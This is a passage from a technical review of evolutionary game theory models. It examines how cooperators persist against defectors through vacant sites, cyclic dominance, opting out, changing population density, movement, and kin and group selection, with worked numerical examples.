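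Smirnov simulated 1,000 individuals, 30% of them cooperators at the start, with d = 4, a = 3, b = 2 and c = 1 and up to four rounds per pair. At a survival cost of 1, defectors took over. An exploited cooperator breaks even at that cost, so a defector can exploit it for all four rounds and gain 12 units after costs, compared with 8 for each of two cooperators. At a cost of 2, cooperators took over. An exploited cooperator then dies after one round, so the defector gains only 2 from the partnership, while two cooperators gain 4 each over four rounds. Cooperators lose this advantage if the cost is so high that nobody survives the first round.

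This result depends on partners staying together, so that a defector who ruins its partner bears part of the loss. It does not depend on space, since Smirnov pairs individuals at random and no cooperator has to reach an empty site. In Sella and Lachmann's model, by contrast, everyone at a site meets everyone else at every step, so a defector loses almost nothing when one of its victims dies.

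## Vacant sites and rock-paper-scissors cycles

In many spatial models with vacant sites, cooperators settle the vacant sites, defectors replace them, and the defectors die, leaving the sites vacant again. Because each state gives way to the next, as in rock-paper-scissors, some researchers treat a vacancy as a third strategy. However, a vacancy does not compete for sites as a strategy does, and this affects how stable the cycle is.

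### What cyclic dominance requires

Three types show cyclic dominance if the first displaces the second, the second displaces the third, and the third displaces the first. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) gives the usual test of whether one type can displace another, which is whether it increases when rare in a population of the other.

*Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two ways a type A can displace a type B that it beats. A may replace B with another A, or it may remove B and leave the site vacant, in which case any type can then reproduce into it. Vacant sites in this scheme are a fourth state, outside the cycle of three types.

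In the three-state site model, cooperators reproduce into vacancies and defectors replace cooperators, as in a rock-paper-scissors cycle. The third step, in which vacancies replace defectors, does not fit, because a population of defectors dies out with the same probability whatever is next to it. Vacancies do meet the criterion of increasing when rare, since they would soon become common in a lattice of defectors, but they would appear just as fast if there were none to begin with.

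The difference is visible in the mean-field equations, where defector sites become vacant at the rate P_d·p_d. If vacancies displaced defectors on contact, the rate would be γ·p_d·p_e, with γ a constant, and without mutation the model would be a true rock-paper-scissors game. In a very large well-mixed population, the shares in such a game circle the steady state forever without approaching it. In a finite population, chance eliminates two of the three types after a time roughly proportional to the population's size. With the actual rate, the mean-field shares settle down. Running out of vacancies also cannot stop the cycle, because deaths create new ones, whereas a strategy that has disappeared can return only by mutation or from outside.

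By this definition, the life cycle of a site is a predator-prey cycle rather than cyclic dominance, because the predator starves instead of being displaced by a third type.

### When everyone dies at the same rate

The comparison with rock-paper-scissors appears in a model by Júnior, Amaral and Wardil (2019), in *Moderate death rates can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*. Each site on a 100 × 100 lattice holds at most one individual, which plays with its four nearest neighbours. The payoffs are those of Nowak and May (a = 1, d = T and b = c = 0). All individuals have the same death rate, written here as δ. An individual with total payoff U reproduces at the rate

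w·(1 + U),

where w is the fraction of its neighbouring sites that are vacant. The offspring takes one of those sites.

In a well-mixed population, both types find the same share of vacant sites, so the type with the higher payoff always grows faster. The two can coexist only if T = 1. On the lattice, the result also depends on the death rate. At T = 5, the simulations pass through four outcomes as δ rises:

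| Death rate | Who survives |
|---|---|
| Low | Defectors only |
| Moderate | Both types |
| Higher | Cooperators only |
| Above about 1.2 | Nobody |

When the temptation to defect is weaker (T = 2), cooperators can also survive at low death rates, but they are most common at moderate ones. When T = 1, defectors have no advantage and disappear.

Moderate death rates help cooperators by breaking up the population. When few individuals die, the lattice is nearly full and defectors can easily reach cooperators. When more die, small groups become isolated, and since offspring stay next to their parents, each group depends on what its own members produce. In an isolated 2 × 2 block of cooperators, each has two partners and two vacant neighbouring sites, so its birth rate is 0.5·(1 + 2) = 1.5. In the same block of defectors, the birth rate is 0.5. At a death rate of 1, the block of cooperators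 therefore tends to grow, while the block of defectors tends to shrink.

Without cooperators, defectors have a birth rate of at most 1, so they die out when the death rate is above 1. This is the counterpart of Sella and Lachmann's condition b < 1. In this range, with T = 10 and δ = 1.1, Júnior and colleagues observed repeated cycles. Cooperators multiplied, defectors exploited them, births fell and vacancies spread. The remaining cooperators, now in small isolated clusters, then began to multiply again.

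Júnior and colleagues liken this to cyclic dominance with vacancies as the third strategy. But vacancies spread here because births no longer keep up with a constant death rate, so the objection above applies. The swings in the totals also become smaller on larger lattices and would vanish on an infinite one. Turnover could still continue locally, since many areas going through the same cycle at different times would produce steady totals.

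The outcome with only cooperators lasts because there is no mutation, so no new defectors appear after the last one dies. In Sella and Lachmann's model, mutation would soon introduce new defectors and start another invasion.

### How vacancies separate the two types

A vacancy can help cooperators without displacing anyone. Kim, Son and Park (2026), in *Effects of spatial environmental noise on evolution of cooperation*, place individuals on a line, each with up to two neighbours. A cooperator pays a cost to give each neighbour a benefit of 1. When an individual with total payoff p comes up for updating, it dies with probability 1/(1 + A·eᵖ), where A is the quality of the environment. A neighbour's offspring can later fill the site. With A = 0.9 and a cost of 0.6, the formula gives these probabilities of death:

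| | Both neighbours of its own type | One neighbour of each type |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 33% | 58% |
| Defector | 53% | 29% |

Defectors do better where they touch cooperators. But once a death at the border opens a gap, both types expand into it, and cooperators expand faster because fewer of them die behind the front. The stronger effect determines which way the border moves. With these values, the two types coexisted in separate stretches of the line.

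Kim and colleagues then let the quality of each site fluctuate over time. This raised average death rates, which allowed cooperators to prevail under some conditions where defectors had prevailed, but it also widened the range of conditions under which the whole population died out. Permanent differences between sites hardly changed the conditions under which each type prevailed.

Chen, Wu and Guan (2025), in *Three-state coevolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedback*, compare vacancies to individuals who decline to play, because both act as a buffer. In their model, cooperators improve a shared environment and defectors degrade it, and a poor environment raises everyone's risk of death. When cooperators gather into dense groups, the environment recovers. Defectors then invade, and the population collapses and stays small until cooperators happen to form dense groups again.

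These booms came at irregular intervals. When the environment changed slowly, however, the swings could die down and leave small, lasting clusters of cooperators. The environment then stayed good enough during an invasion for cooperators to win back ground before the population collapsed. The same rules can therefore produce turnover or lasting clusters, depending on how quickly defection damages the environment.

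Vacancies do not always lead to a cycle. In *Binary birth-death dynamics and the expansion of cooperation* (2014), defectors also need cooperators to survive, but they cannot penetrate compact groups of cooperators and persist only as a thin front along the edge. In *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, Köppl, Lanchier and Mercer (2024) proved that if the other three payoffs are fixed, a strategy takes over completely when its members benefit one another enough. A block of that strategy outlives its neighbours and grows into the sites they leave. The proof does not settle the prisoner's dilemma, because there the payoff a must stay below the payoff d and so cannot rise indefinitely while d is fixed.

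The effect of vacant sites also depends on whether individuals can settle them. *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (2025) examines permanently uninhabitable sites. These can separate groups, but cooperators cannot re-establish themselves there.

### Loners who opt out

Loners are a full third strategy. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, study a version of the dilemma for groups, in which N randomly chosen individuals have the option to play. Each cooperator contributes 1 unit to a pool. The pool is multiplied by r and shared equally among all participants, including defectors, who contribute nothing. Loners stay out and receive a fixed income σ, which is more than each player earns in a group of defectors but less than the r − 1 each earns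 in a group of cooperators.

Defectors do best when most individuals cooperate, but once most defect, the pool is nearly empty and loners do better. Cooperation returns when most individuals are loners, because only small groups form. A cooperator in a group of S participants gets back r/S of its own contribution, so it gains by contributing if S is less than r.

Defectors still earn more than the cooperators in their own group, yet cooperators can earn more on average across groups. Hauert and colleagues give an example with r = 5 and two groups of ten. In the first group, eight cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 4 each. In the second, two cooperators earn nothing and eight defectors earn 1 each. Cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6, because most cooperators are in the higher-earning group.

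The smallest group has two participants, so lasting cycles in a well-mixed population need r > 2. At lower r, cooperation appears only in short bursts between long periods dominated by loners. Even when the cycles last, each strategy's long-run average payoff under the replicator equation equals σ, so no strategy does better than it would without the game.

Neighbourhoods make the cycle easier to sustain. Szabó and Hauert (2002), in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, simulated groups of five on a lattice with σ = 1. Without loners, cooperators survived only if r was above about 4.53. With loners, all three strategies coexisted from just above r = 2 up to about 4.6, where loners disappeared. Loners invaded areas of defectors, and cooperators then invaded the loners.

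For the two-player prisoner's dilemma, Szabó and Hauert's *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation* shows that the outcome depends heavily on how neighbours are arranged. A well-mixed population ends up as all loners. On a square lattice, all three strategies can persist, with different sites at different stages of the cycle. Szabó and Hauert then gave each player four partners at random instead of four adjacent ones. At high temptation, the whole population cycled together. At T = 1.8, with a million players, about 87% of runs ended with only loners and 13% with only defectors. As with patches of predators and prey, the cycle was least likely to end when different places were at different stages.

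In these models, defectors give way to loners because loners have a fixed income. A defector among other defectors earns nothing, so it copies a neighbouring loner that earns more, but it cannot copy a vacant site. A lone cooperator among loners has no one to play with and earns only σ. At least two cooperators are therefore needed to displace loners, whereas a single cooperator can found a population on one of Sella and Lachmann's empty sites.

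All three choices also coexist in experiments with people. Szolnoki and colleagues report one in which 90 students played in groups of five, and all three choices persisted even with σ = 2.5 and r = 3. At those values, each member of a group made up entirely of cooperators earns only 2, so opting out should always win. The coexistence of the three strategies is therefore weak evidence that a cycle maintains them.

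### Cycles without a third strategy

A cycle can also arise with only cooperators and defectors if a player's chance of switching depends on how long ago it last switched. *Dynamically generated cyclic dominance in spatial prisoner's dilemma games* (Szolnoki, Wang and colleagues, 2010) models this on a lattice. After a player changes strategy, its chance of copying a neighbour falls to 1% of the normal value for a set number of steps.

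Suppose a cooperator takes a site from a defector by chance. At first, the surrounding defectors can rarely convert it back. If another cooperator appears next to it then, the two support each other and can convert defectors whose reluctance to change has worn off. Later the cooperators become easy to convert too, and defectors invade them. The sequence is old defector, young cooperator, old cooperator, young defector and old defector again. The changes of strategy need a neighbour, and the changes from young to old happen with time. Cooperators survived as travelling waves at T = 1.3, well above the limit without the rule.

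This model resembles the life cycle of a site more closely than the loner cycle does, since a defector population also becomes a vacancy without contact with a neighbour. Rock-paper-scissors games on networks with long-range links can produce large oscillations, but the shares in this model stayed constant on random networks. Szolnoki and colleagues suggest this may be because some changes need no contact. The time-driven steps in the life cycle of a site may have a similar steadying effect.

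*Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in neutral populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017) completes the cycle with a second population. The two populations compete for sites on a shared lattice, but individuals play only with members of their own population. Defectors in population 1 exploit that population's cooperators but get nothing from the cooperators in population 2, who still benefit from one another and can therefore take over the defectors' sites. Defectors in population 2 then invade the cooperators there, and cooperators from population 1 displace those defectors in turn.

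Cooperators survived only up to a temptation to defect of about T = 1.04 with one population, but up to about T = 2.85 with two populations that had the same T. In well-mixed populations, cooperators died out as soon as T exceeded 1, however many populations there were.

Szolnoki and Perc also found an effect characteristic of cyclic dominance, in which strengthening one type benefits the type that displaces it. Raising the temptation in population 2 alone made its defectors more successful against its cooperators. This increased the number of cooperators in population 1, which displace population 2's defectors.

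### Cooperators chased by defectors

*Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki, 2013) reports "evolutionary chasing", the hardest case to classify. In its model, as in Sella and Lachmann's, a site can hold many individuals or none. Individuals inherit the speed and direction in which they tend to migrate, and these traits can evolve.

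Groups of cooperators grew and moved across the lattice in a shared direction. Mutant defectors then appeared among them, moved in the same direction and exploited them until the groups had almost disappeared. Meanwhile, new groups of cooperators arose elsewhere. The whole population died out less often when the direction of movement could evolve than when everyone moved at random or in one fixed direction.

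Cooperators escape from defectors, but neither they nor any third type displaces defectors, so this is not cyclic dominance. It does match the basic description of dynamic persistence, since cooperation outlasts each local group. However, dynamic persistence also requires migrating cooperators to found the new groups, and it is uncertain whether they do or whether the founders are defectors that mutated into cooperators. With enough such mutants, cooperation can last even when cooperator groups fail to replace themselves.

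Ichinose and colleagues attribute the new groups to mutation. When they turned off mutation between the two strategies, the chasing stopped. Cooperators multiplied without limit in 89 of 100 runs, and everyone died out in the other 11. But turning off mutation removed new defectors as well as new cooperators, and the 89 runs suggest that cooperators did very well without mutants.

In a second, more informative test, Ichinose and colleagues placed all individuals at one site, with a single defector among them and no mutation. In some runs, defectors invaded the growing group from within, and no new groups of cooperators appeared afterwards. This supports their explanation, although starting from one site also gave the cooperators little chance to spread before the invasion. Allowing cooperators to mutate into defectors, but not the reverse, would show whether migrants alone could sustain the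 chase.

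## Coexistence through changing population density

Loners help cooperators in the public goods game by keeping groups small. Lower population density has the same effect without a third strategy, because fewer individuals are available to form a group. If defectors lower the density and low density favours cooperators, the two can coexist even in a well-mixed population.

The public goods game is the many-player form of the prisoner's dilemma. In a group of N players, each unit contributed returns r/N to its contributor, where r is again the factor that multiplies the pool. If r is between 1 and N, a player earns more by withholding, whatever the others do, yet each player earns r − 1 if all contribute and nothing if all withhold. With two players and r = 1.5, the payoffs in the notation used so far are d = 0.75, a = 0.5, b = 0 and c = −0.25, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

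### Groups that shrink with the population

*Ecological public goods games* (Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli, 2008) analyses the ecological version of the game for a well-mixed population. In this version, N is only the maximum size of a group. The densities of cooperators and defectors, as fractions of the available space, are u and v, and the vacant fraction is w = 1 − u − v. Each of the other N − 1 places in a player's group stays empty with probability w. As in the game with loners, a cooperator's share of the return on its own contribution exceeds that contribution when the group has fewer than r players.

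This creates a feedback loop. In a crowded population, groups are large and defectors increase relative to cooperators. The pools then shrink, births fall and the density drops. Once groups are small enough, the trend reverses in favor of cooperators, and the density recovers.

Wakano, Nowak and Hauert (2009), in *Spatial dynamics of ecological public goods*, write the growth of the two types as

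du/dt = u·[w·(f_coop + β) − δ]

dv/dt = v·[w·(f_def + β) − δ].

Here β is the baseline birth rate and δ the death rate. (The original letters are b and d, which stand for payoffs in the two-player game.) The factor w reduces births as space fills up. Averaging over all group sizes gives the payoffs

f_def = r·[u/(u + v)]·[1 − (1 − w^N)/(N·(1 − w))]

f_def − f_coop = 1 + (r − 1)·w^(N−1) − (r/N)·(1 − w^N)/(1 − w).

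The second line is the average net cost of contributing, which depends on the density but not on the mix of the two types. The middle term accounts for players without partners, who do not play and so incur no cost.

With N = 8, β = 1, δ = 1.2 and r = 2.34, a contributor gains 0.17 from its own unit in a pair, loses 0.22 in a group of three and loses more in larger groups. The gains and losses balance at a density of about 14%. Wakano and colleagues estimate the average group size as N times the density and describe cooperators as thriving once this average is below r. By that rule, cooperators would gain on defectors at any density below 29%, about twice the 14% that the exact formula gives.

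For a population with equal numbers of both types, the equations give these growth rates per unit of time:

| Density | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −30% | −11% |
| 20% | −0.2% | +4.9% |
| 10% | +2.6% | +0.3% |
| 5% | −4.2% | −7.4% |

At 40% density, both types decline, and cooperators decline faster. At 10%, both grow, and cooperators grow faster. At 5%, cooperators still do better than defectors, but encounters are so rare that both types decline. Ecologists call such a disadvantage at low density an Allee effect. Cooperators can recover only if their share rises enough before the population becomes too sparse.

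### When a well-mixed population survives

With δ above β, defectors cannot survive alone, as in Sella and Lachmann's model. For N = 8, β = 1 and δ = 1.2, the outcome depends on r as follows:

| r | Outcome from a favourable start |
|---|---|
| Below 2.3658 | Everyone dies out |
| 2.3658 to 3.52 | Both types coexist, after swings that die down |
| 3.52 to 6.53 | Both types coexist, without such swings |
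| Above 6.53 | Only cooperators remain |

A population that starts with too few individuals or too many defectors dies out in every row. Just below the threshold of 2.3658, a steady mix of the two types exists but is unstable. At r = 2.34 it consists of 6.2% cooperators and 7.5% defectors. *Pattern formation and chaos in spatial ecological public goods games* (Wakano and Hauert, 2011) calculates growth rates near this mix, which imply that each swing lasts about 46 units of time and is almost 50% larger than the one before. Eventually a swing takes the density so low that the population cannot recover.

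The feedback therefore rarely produces endless cycles in a well-mixed population. Hauert (2006), in *Evolutionary games and population dynamics*, reports them only in a very small range of r just below the threshold, and they do not occur when β = 1.

Cooperators and defectors can coexist even in an environment mild enough for defectors to survive alone. With δ = 0.8, defectors on their own persist at a density of 20%, and Hauert and colleagues still found coexistence for r between about 2.55 and 7.1. The more important requirement is that r exceeds 2. The smallest group that plays is a pair, so at lower values a contributor always gets back less than one unit from the unit it contributes, and defectors do better at every density.

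This requirement limits the exception to the rule that mixing destroys cooperation. Cooperators recover in a well-mixed population because low density removes the dilemma, since contributing is the better move in a pair. This cannot happen in a two-player prisoner's dilemma because its groups cannot get any smaller. Consistent with this, Zhang and Hui found that variable density alone does not let cooperators invade. However, their two-player model also produced coexistence and lasting cycles when individuals met their own type more often than chance predicts.

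### Adding movement

Wakano and colleagues then let both types spread across a continuous two-dimensional area:

∂u/∂t = D_coop·∇²u + u·[w·(f_coop + β) − δ]

∂v/∂t = D_def·∇²v + v·[w·(f_def + β) − δ].

The term ∇²u is positive where cooperators are sparser than in the immediate surroundings and negative where they are denser. Diffusion therefore moves individuals from dense places to sparse ones at rates set by D_coop and D_def.

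In one simulation, r was 2.34 and defectors diffused twice as fast as cooperators. The area started empty except for a disc in the centre, where each type had a density of 10%. A well-mixed population would die out at this r, but here both types spread outwards in symmetrical patterns that later became irregular and never settled. The equations preserve symmetry, so the irregularity came from rounding errors that the dynamics magnified. Such sensitivity is typical of chaos, which Wakano and Hauert confirmed by slightly changing the densities and measuring how fast the results diverged from the original simulation.

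In another simulation, r was only 2.24 and defectors diffused ten times as fast as cooperators. The population again survived, this time in stationary spots and stripes. Wakano and colleagues call survival below the well-mixed threshold *diffusion-induced coexistence*. Above the threshold, fast-moving defectors can also break up a uniform mix into stationary patterns with a higher total density and a larger share of cooperators.

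The population can survive close to the threshold even if defectors don't move faster than cooperators, since changing patterns also appeared when both types moved at the same rate. When cooperators moved faster, space had almost no effect except in a small range near the threshold. Wakano and colleagues justify making defectors faster by arguing that defectors exhaust the resources around them and have to move on, while cooperators benefit from staying where they have built up a resource. This is plausible for some organisms but is an added assumption. In Sella and Lachmann's model, both types migrate at the same rate.

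### Why fast defectors can help

The stationary patterns form through what Wakano and colleagues call activation and inhibition. Suppose one place has slightly more cooperators than its surroundings. At low density, their extra contributions raise the birth rates of both cooperators and defectors there, so the difference grows (activation). The additional defectors limit this growth (inhibition). If they stayed, they could exploit the cooperators there until the local population collapsed, but fast-moving defectors soon leave.

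Defectors then reduce the number of cooperators in a ring around the original patch. With few cooperators to exploit, defectors become scarce in the ring as well. Fewer defectors reach the area beyond the ring, so cooperators can form another dense patch there. The process repeats until patches are spread across the whole area at roughly regular distances.

This explanation does not apply when cooperators and defectors diffuse at the same rate. Near the steady mix, equal diffusion makes differences between places grow more slowly than the swings of the population as a whole, so it cannot start a pattern by itself. Wakano and Hauert propose another mechanism for the changing patterns. If enough cooperators diffuse into a nearly empty area, they set off a burst of growth. Defectors exploit this growth, and after some swings both types disappear locally. Meanwhile, individuals diffuse into neighbouring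 areas and can set off new bursts there. The population survives if new bursts begin before the old ones end.

Wakano and Hauert observed frequent local extinctions of this kind at r = 2.34, followed by recovery through migration from nearby. This chaotic state is the part of the model closest to dynamic persistence, and the requirement that new bursts start in time resembles the replacement condition. They could not rule out that the chaotic state is only a very long transition to extinction. The stationary spots and stripes have no such turnover, because each patch of cooperators stays in place.

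### Why a fixed density removes cooperation

If q is the cooperators' share of a well-mixed population, the growth equations give

dq/dt = −w·q·(1 − q)·(f_def − f_coop).

At a fixed density, the payoff difference between cooperators and defectors is constant, so the same type always gains. Above the break-even density, defectors gain. Diffusion does not help cooperators, because it carries some defectors into every part of the area. Wakano and colleagues found that cooperation disappeared whether or not the model included space. On Nowak and May's full lattice, by contrast, a cluster of cooperators can keep defectors out of its interior.

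*Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games* (2019) reports similar results from a separate model. When the value of the good rises in proportion to the share of cooperators nearby, the population ends up with only one type. Coexistence becomes more likely when population size affects how many individuals share the good.

### How this differs from turnover among separate populations

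Wakano and colleagues describe their equations as the limit of models in which migration links separate patches, including Sella and Lachmann's. This is accurate for the spatial structure, but taking the limit removes chance, so single cooperators can no longer found populations free of defectors.

With equal diffusion rates, a continuous version of Sella and Lachmann's model would therefore fail in the same way as Das Bairagya and Chakraborty's ant colonies. Ecological public goods avoid this failure because cooperators increase relative to defectors wherever the population is sparse, even if defectors are already present.

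Founding also works differently, because a lone cooperator cannot start a population. In the ecological public goods game with r = 2.34, cooperators without any defectors settle at a density of about 48%, but only if they start above about 2.7%. Below that, they meet too rarely to replace themselves, so an empty area can only be settled if enough cooperators arrive from neighbouring areas.

Random movement can sustain cooperation even without low population density. In *Examining the role of individual movement in promoting coexistence*, Burgess, Lorenzi and colleagues (2017) simulated a two-player prisoner's dilemma on a grid where cooperators and defectors moved by the same rules and each point could hold many individuals. A defector received 0.07 against a cooperator and 0.001 against another defector, while a cooperator received 0.02 against another cooperator and nothing against a defector.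 Individuals turned their accumulated payoff into offspring. Over the lifetime maximum of 400 encounters, a cooperator that met only cooperators could produce eight offspring, while a defector that met only defectors could produce only 0.4.

Burgess and colleagues placed one defector among 49,999 cooperators. Its descendants spread outwards in a ring and left a sparse population behind. Clusters of cooperators then grew, defectors followed them, and the number of cooperators there fell sharply. Over 5,000 generations, the population averaged about 82,000 cooperators and 24,000 defectors. Without defectors, the cooperators would have reached about 336,000.

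There was no mutation, so every new cluster of cooperators descended from earlier cooperators. This makes the result better evidence for recolonization than Ichinose and colleagues' chases, where mutants may have founded the new groups. But it is an easier test than Sella and Lachmann's in one respect, because defectors could enter a cluster only from outside.

### When movement depends on the surroundings

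Wakano and colleagues fix each type's diffusion rate, but real organisms often move more in some conditions than in others. *Ecological feedback on diffusion dynamics* (Park and Gokhale, 2019) lets the defectors' rate depend on the local density and mix of types. Park and Gokhale tried 16 such rules at r = 2.32, below the well-mixed threshold. When defectors moved slowly in sparse areas, the population tended to form dots or chaotic patterns, which usually appear close to the conditions for extinction. Other rules tended to produce stripes, which appear further from those conditions.

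They then compared two rules for defectors' movement in more detail. Under the first, based on bacterial growth, defectors moved fastest at medium densities in evenly mixed places. Under the second, based on human migration, they moved fastest where the density was very low or very high. Below the threshold, the population survived under a wider range of conditions with the second rule, and the striped patterns that formed contained a larger share of cooperators. One possible reason is that defectors who quickly leave sparse areas give the cooperators there more time to recover.

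Direction matters as well as speed. Funk and Hauert (2019), in *Directed migration shapes cooperation in spatial ecological public goods games*, added four kinds of directed movement to random diffusion. Below the threshold, they had these effects:

| Added movement | Effect |
|---|---|
| Cooperators move towards cooperators | Patterns form and survival becomes more likely |
| Defectors move away from defectors | Patterns form and survival becomes more likely |
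| Defectors move towards cooperators | Densities even out and extinction becomes more likely |
| Cooperators move away from defectors | Densities even out and extinction becomes more likely |

Cooperators who flee from defectors spread out too thinly to support one another, and the defectors follow them. Defectors who avoid one another leave places where cooperators can build up. Cooperators who seek each other out can even eliminate defectors, but this result is less reliable because the attraction strengthens itself until the density jumps abruptly from one point to the next. The outcome of the simulation then depends on the grid's resolution.

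A newer model casts further doubt on whether attraction among cooperators generally helps. *Pattern Formation in a Spatial Public Goods Dilemma* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) represents the public good as a substance that cooperators produce, cooperators and defectors both consume, and diffusion spreads. Fast-moving defectors again led to patterns with more cooperation and more of the good for a wide range of rates. But when patterns arose because cooperators moved strongly towards the good, both cooperation and the amount of the good tended to fall.

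The newer model's result may differ from Funk and Hauert's partly because its cooperators are drawn to the good, which can diffuse away from the cooperators who made it, rather than to other cooperators. The local rules also differ. With the default values, defectors get more growth from each unit of the good but have a higher natural death rate, so cooperators grow faster whenever the level of the good is below 0.7. Cooperators can therefore recover when the good is scarce, even if the population is dense.

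## Whether persistence by turnover is kin selection or group selection

Biologists usually explain costly help by kin selection or group selection. Kin selection favours helping when those who benefit tend to share the helper's genes, usually because they are relatives. Group selection favours it when groups with more helpers grow faster, or found more new groups, than other groups. Turnover seems to involve both, since each of Sella and Lachmann's populations descends from one founder and populations differ in how many new ones they found. Yet *Dynamic-persistence of cooperation in public good games when group size is dynamic* (Janssen and Goldstone, 2006) presents a similar process as cooperation evolving without kin selection.

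### Hamilton's rule and the Price equation

In 1964, William Hamilton proposed that natural selection favours helping if

r·B > C,

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness (no longer the multiplier of the public goods game). For full siblings r is one half, so help must bring more than twice what it costs.

*The purpose of adaptation* (2017) defines the three terms statistically. C is the fitness an individual loses through its own helping, with its partner's behaviour held constant. B is the fitness it gains from its partner's helping, with its own behaviour held constant. Relatedness, r, is the statistical association between the inherited behaviours of the two. For groups, *Group selection, kin selection, altruism and cooperation* (van Veelen, 2009) writes r as the probability that a cooperator's group-mate is a cooperator minus the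 probability that a defector's group-mate is a cooperator. This r is 0 when groups form at random and 1 when cooperators and defectors never share a group.

Take two sites with a thousand individuals each and Sella and Lachmann's usual payoffs (a = 1.01, b = 0.95, c = 0.8 and d = 1.2). One step of growth, without mutation or migration, has this average result:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
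| Cooperators and defectors before | 990 and 10 | 100 and 900 | 1,090 and 910 |
| Cooperators and defectors after | 997.8 and 12.0 | 82.1 and 877.5 | 1,079.9 and 889.5 |
| Share of cooperators before | 99.0% | 10.0% | 54.5% |
| Share of cooperators after | 98.8% | 8.6% | 54.8% |

The share of cooperators falls at both sites but rises overall, because the site with more cooperators grows by 1% while the other shrinks by 4%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and biologists have since produced it with bacteria.

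The Price equation, named after George Price, separates the two effects. Let x_k be the share of cooperators at site k, W_k the factor by which that site grows, and W̄ the average of these factors. If the sites start at equal size, the overall share x changes by an amount Δx such that

W̄·Δx = Cov(W_k, x_k) + E(W_k·Δx_k).

The covariance measures the extent to which sites with a higher share of cooperators grow more. The last term is the average change in that share within sites, weighted by their growth. Here the covariance is 0.0112 and the last term is −0.0079. Their sum, divided by W̄ = 0.985, gives the rise of about a third of a percentage point.

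In group-selection terms, selection between groups outweighs selection within them. Van Veelen quotes the biologists David Sloan Wilson and Edward O. Wilson on the two kinds of selection: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups."

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. A cooperator's group-mate is a cooperator 91% of the time, compared with 11% for a defector's group-mate, so relatedness r is about 0.80. Cooperating lowers fitness by 0.19 against a cooperator and 0.15 against a defector, and the benefit of meeting a cooperator also depends slightly on whether the recipient cooperates. The statistical definitions of cost and benefit average these differences, giving C ≈ 0.170 and B ≈ 0.230. Since r·B is 0.184, cooperators have a fitness advantage, r·B − C, of about 0.013, which produces exactly the rise that the Price equation gave.

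This calculation adds up what each individual receives from others, whereas inclusive fitness, the better-known measure, adds up what each individual does for others, weighted by relatedness. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (2016), biologists usually regard the two measures as equivalent because they predict the same response to selection.

Neither account of this single step shows whether cooperation will last. The cooperators' share has risen, but their number has already fallen by about ten. If the two sites remain isolated, the cooperators' overall share climbs for fourteen steps to about 62% and then falls to zero as defectors take over the first site. Cooperators must found new populations to survive longer.

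### Groups without a lattice

Those new populations need not be next to the old ones. In Janssen and Goldstone's model, agents move between groups and play public goods games within their group. An agent's number of offspring depends on its fitness relative to the whole population. Groups of cooperators form, defectors invade them, and the groups die out. Cooperation in the whole population still reaches a high level if migration and mutation are both rare.

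Because reproduction depends on relative fitness, a group of defectors can decline just because agents elsewhere do better. This resembles Sella and Lachmann's suggestion that competition for shared resources might explain why defectors cannot live alone.

The trait-group models that David Sloan Wilson developed in the 1970s are also based on individuals playing locally while competing with everyone. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay*, point out that the usual replicator treatment of public goods games is almost identical to these models. But dividing a population into groups is not enough to sustain cooperation, which disappears in the many-player prisoner's dilemma if groups form at random and last less than a generation.

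Fontanari and Santos found lasting cooperation in short-lived random groups, but they studied the snowdrift game, where players share the cost of a task and doing it alone is better than leaving it undone. When that game is played in pairs and the cost is half the benefit, a well-mixed population settles at two-thirds cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only cooperator in a group would do better by defecting. Groups in that game must last long enough for the descendants of a few cooperators to benefit from one another, as they seem to do in Janssen and Goldstone's model.

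Sella and Lachmann's calculations also suggest that the mechanism does not depend on where the sites are. They note that the mean-field approximation, which ignores the sites' locations, can be treated as a model in its own right. The mechanism does require boundaries between populations and places where a cooperator can start again without defectors.

Group boundaries can even consist of labels. *Cooperation through the Endogenous Evolution of Social Structure* (Hales and Shutters, 2013) describes models in which every individual carries an inherited tag and plays only with others that have the same tag. When a tag mutates, it starts a new group, and when a strategy mutates, it can put a defector into an existing one. In a typical simulation, groups of cooperators repeatedly appeared, lasted for a while, took in defectors and quickly died. Defectors scored highest at any given moment but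 remained rare because they soon destroyed the groups they exploited.

In general, cooperation prevailed if the benefit of helping exceeded its cost and tags mutated much more often than strategies. This resembles the condition D/μ > 1, with tag mutation in the role of migration. Hales and Shutters also report a result by Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak that seems to remove the need for different mutation rates. If all combinations of tag and strategy are equally likely to arise by mutation, cooperators are more common than defectors on average when

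B/C > (K + 1)/(K − 1),

where K is the number of tags. With 10 tags the benefit must exceed the cost by about 22%, and with 100 tags by about 2%.

Mutation still produces founders more often than invaders in that case, because most mutations change the tag. With 10 tags, a cooperator can mutate into 19 other types, of which nine are cooperators with a different tag and only one is a defector with the same tag. Having many tags therefore has some of the same effect as a high rate of tag mutation in the other models.

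### Haystacks and prudent predators

Two older models of group selection contain parts of this process. In Maynard Smith's haystack model of 1964, a fertilised female mouse founds a colony in each haystack. Her descendants breed there for several generations, and selfish mice replace altruistic ones in any colony that contains both. Colonies of altruists produce more mice than selfish colonies. At the end of the season, all the mice leave, mate at random across the whole population and colonise new haystacks.

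Altruism can survive if enough females start colonies without selfish mice and those colonies are productive enough. Selfishness reduces a colony's output but does not kill the colony, and the farmer supplies new haystacks whatever the mice do. In this model, therefore, defectors do not cause local extinction, and a shortage of cooperator populations does not leave more sites to settle. All the colonies also begin and end together, whereas turnover depends on populations being at different stages.

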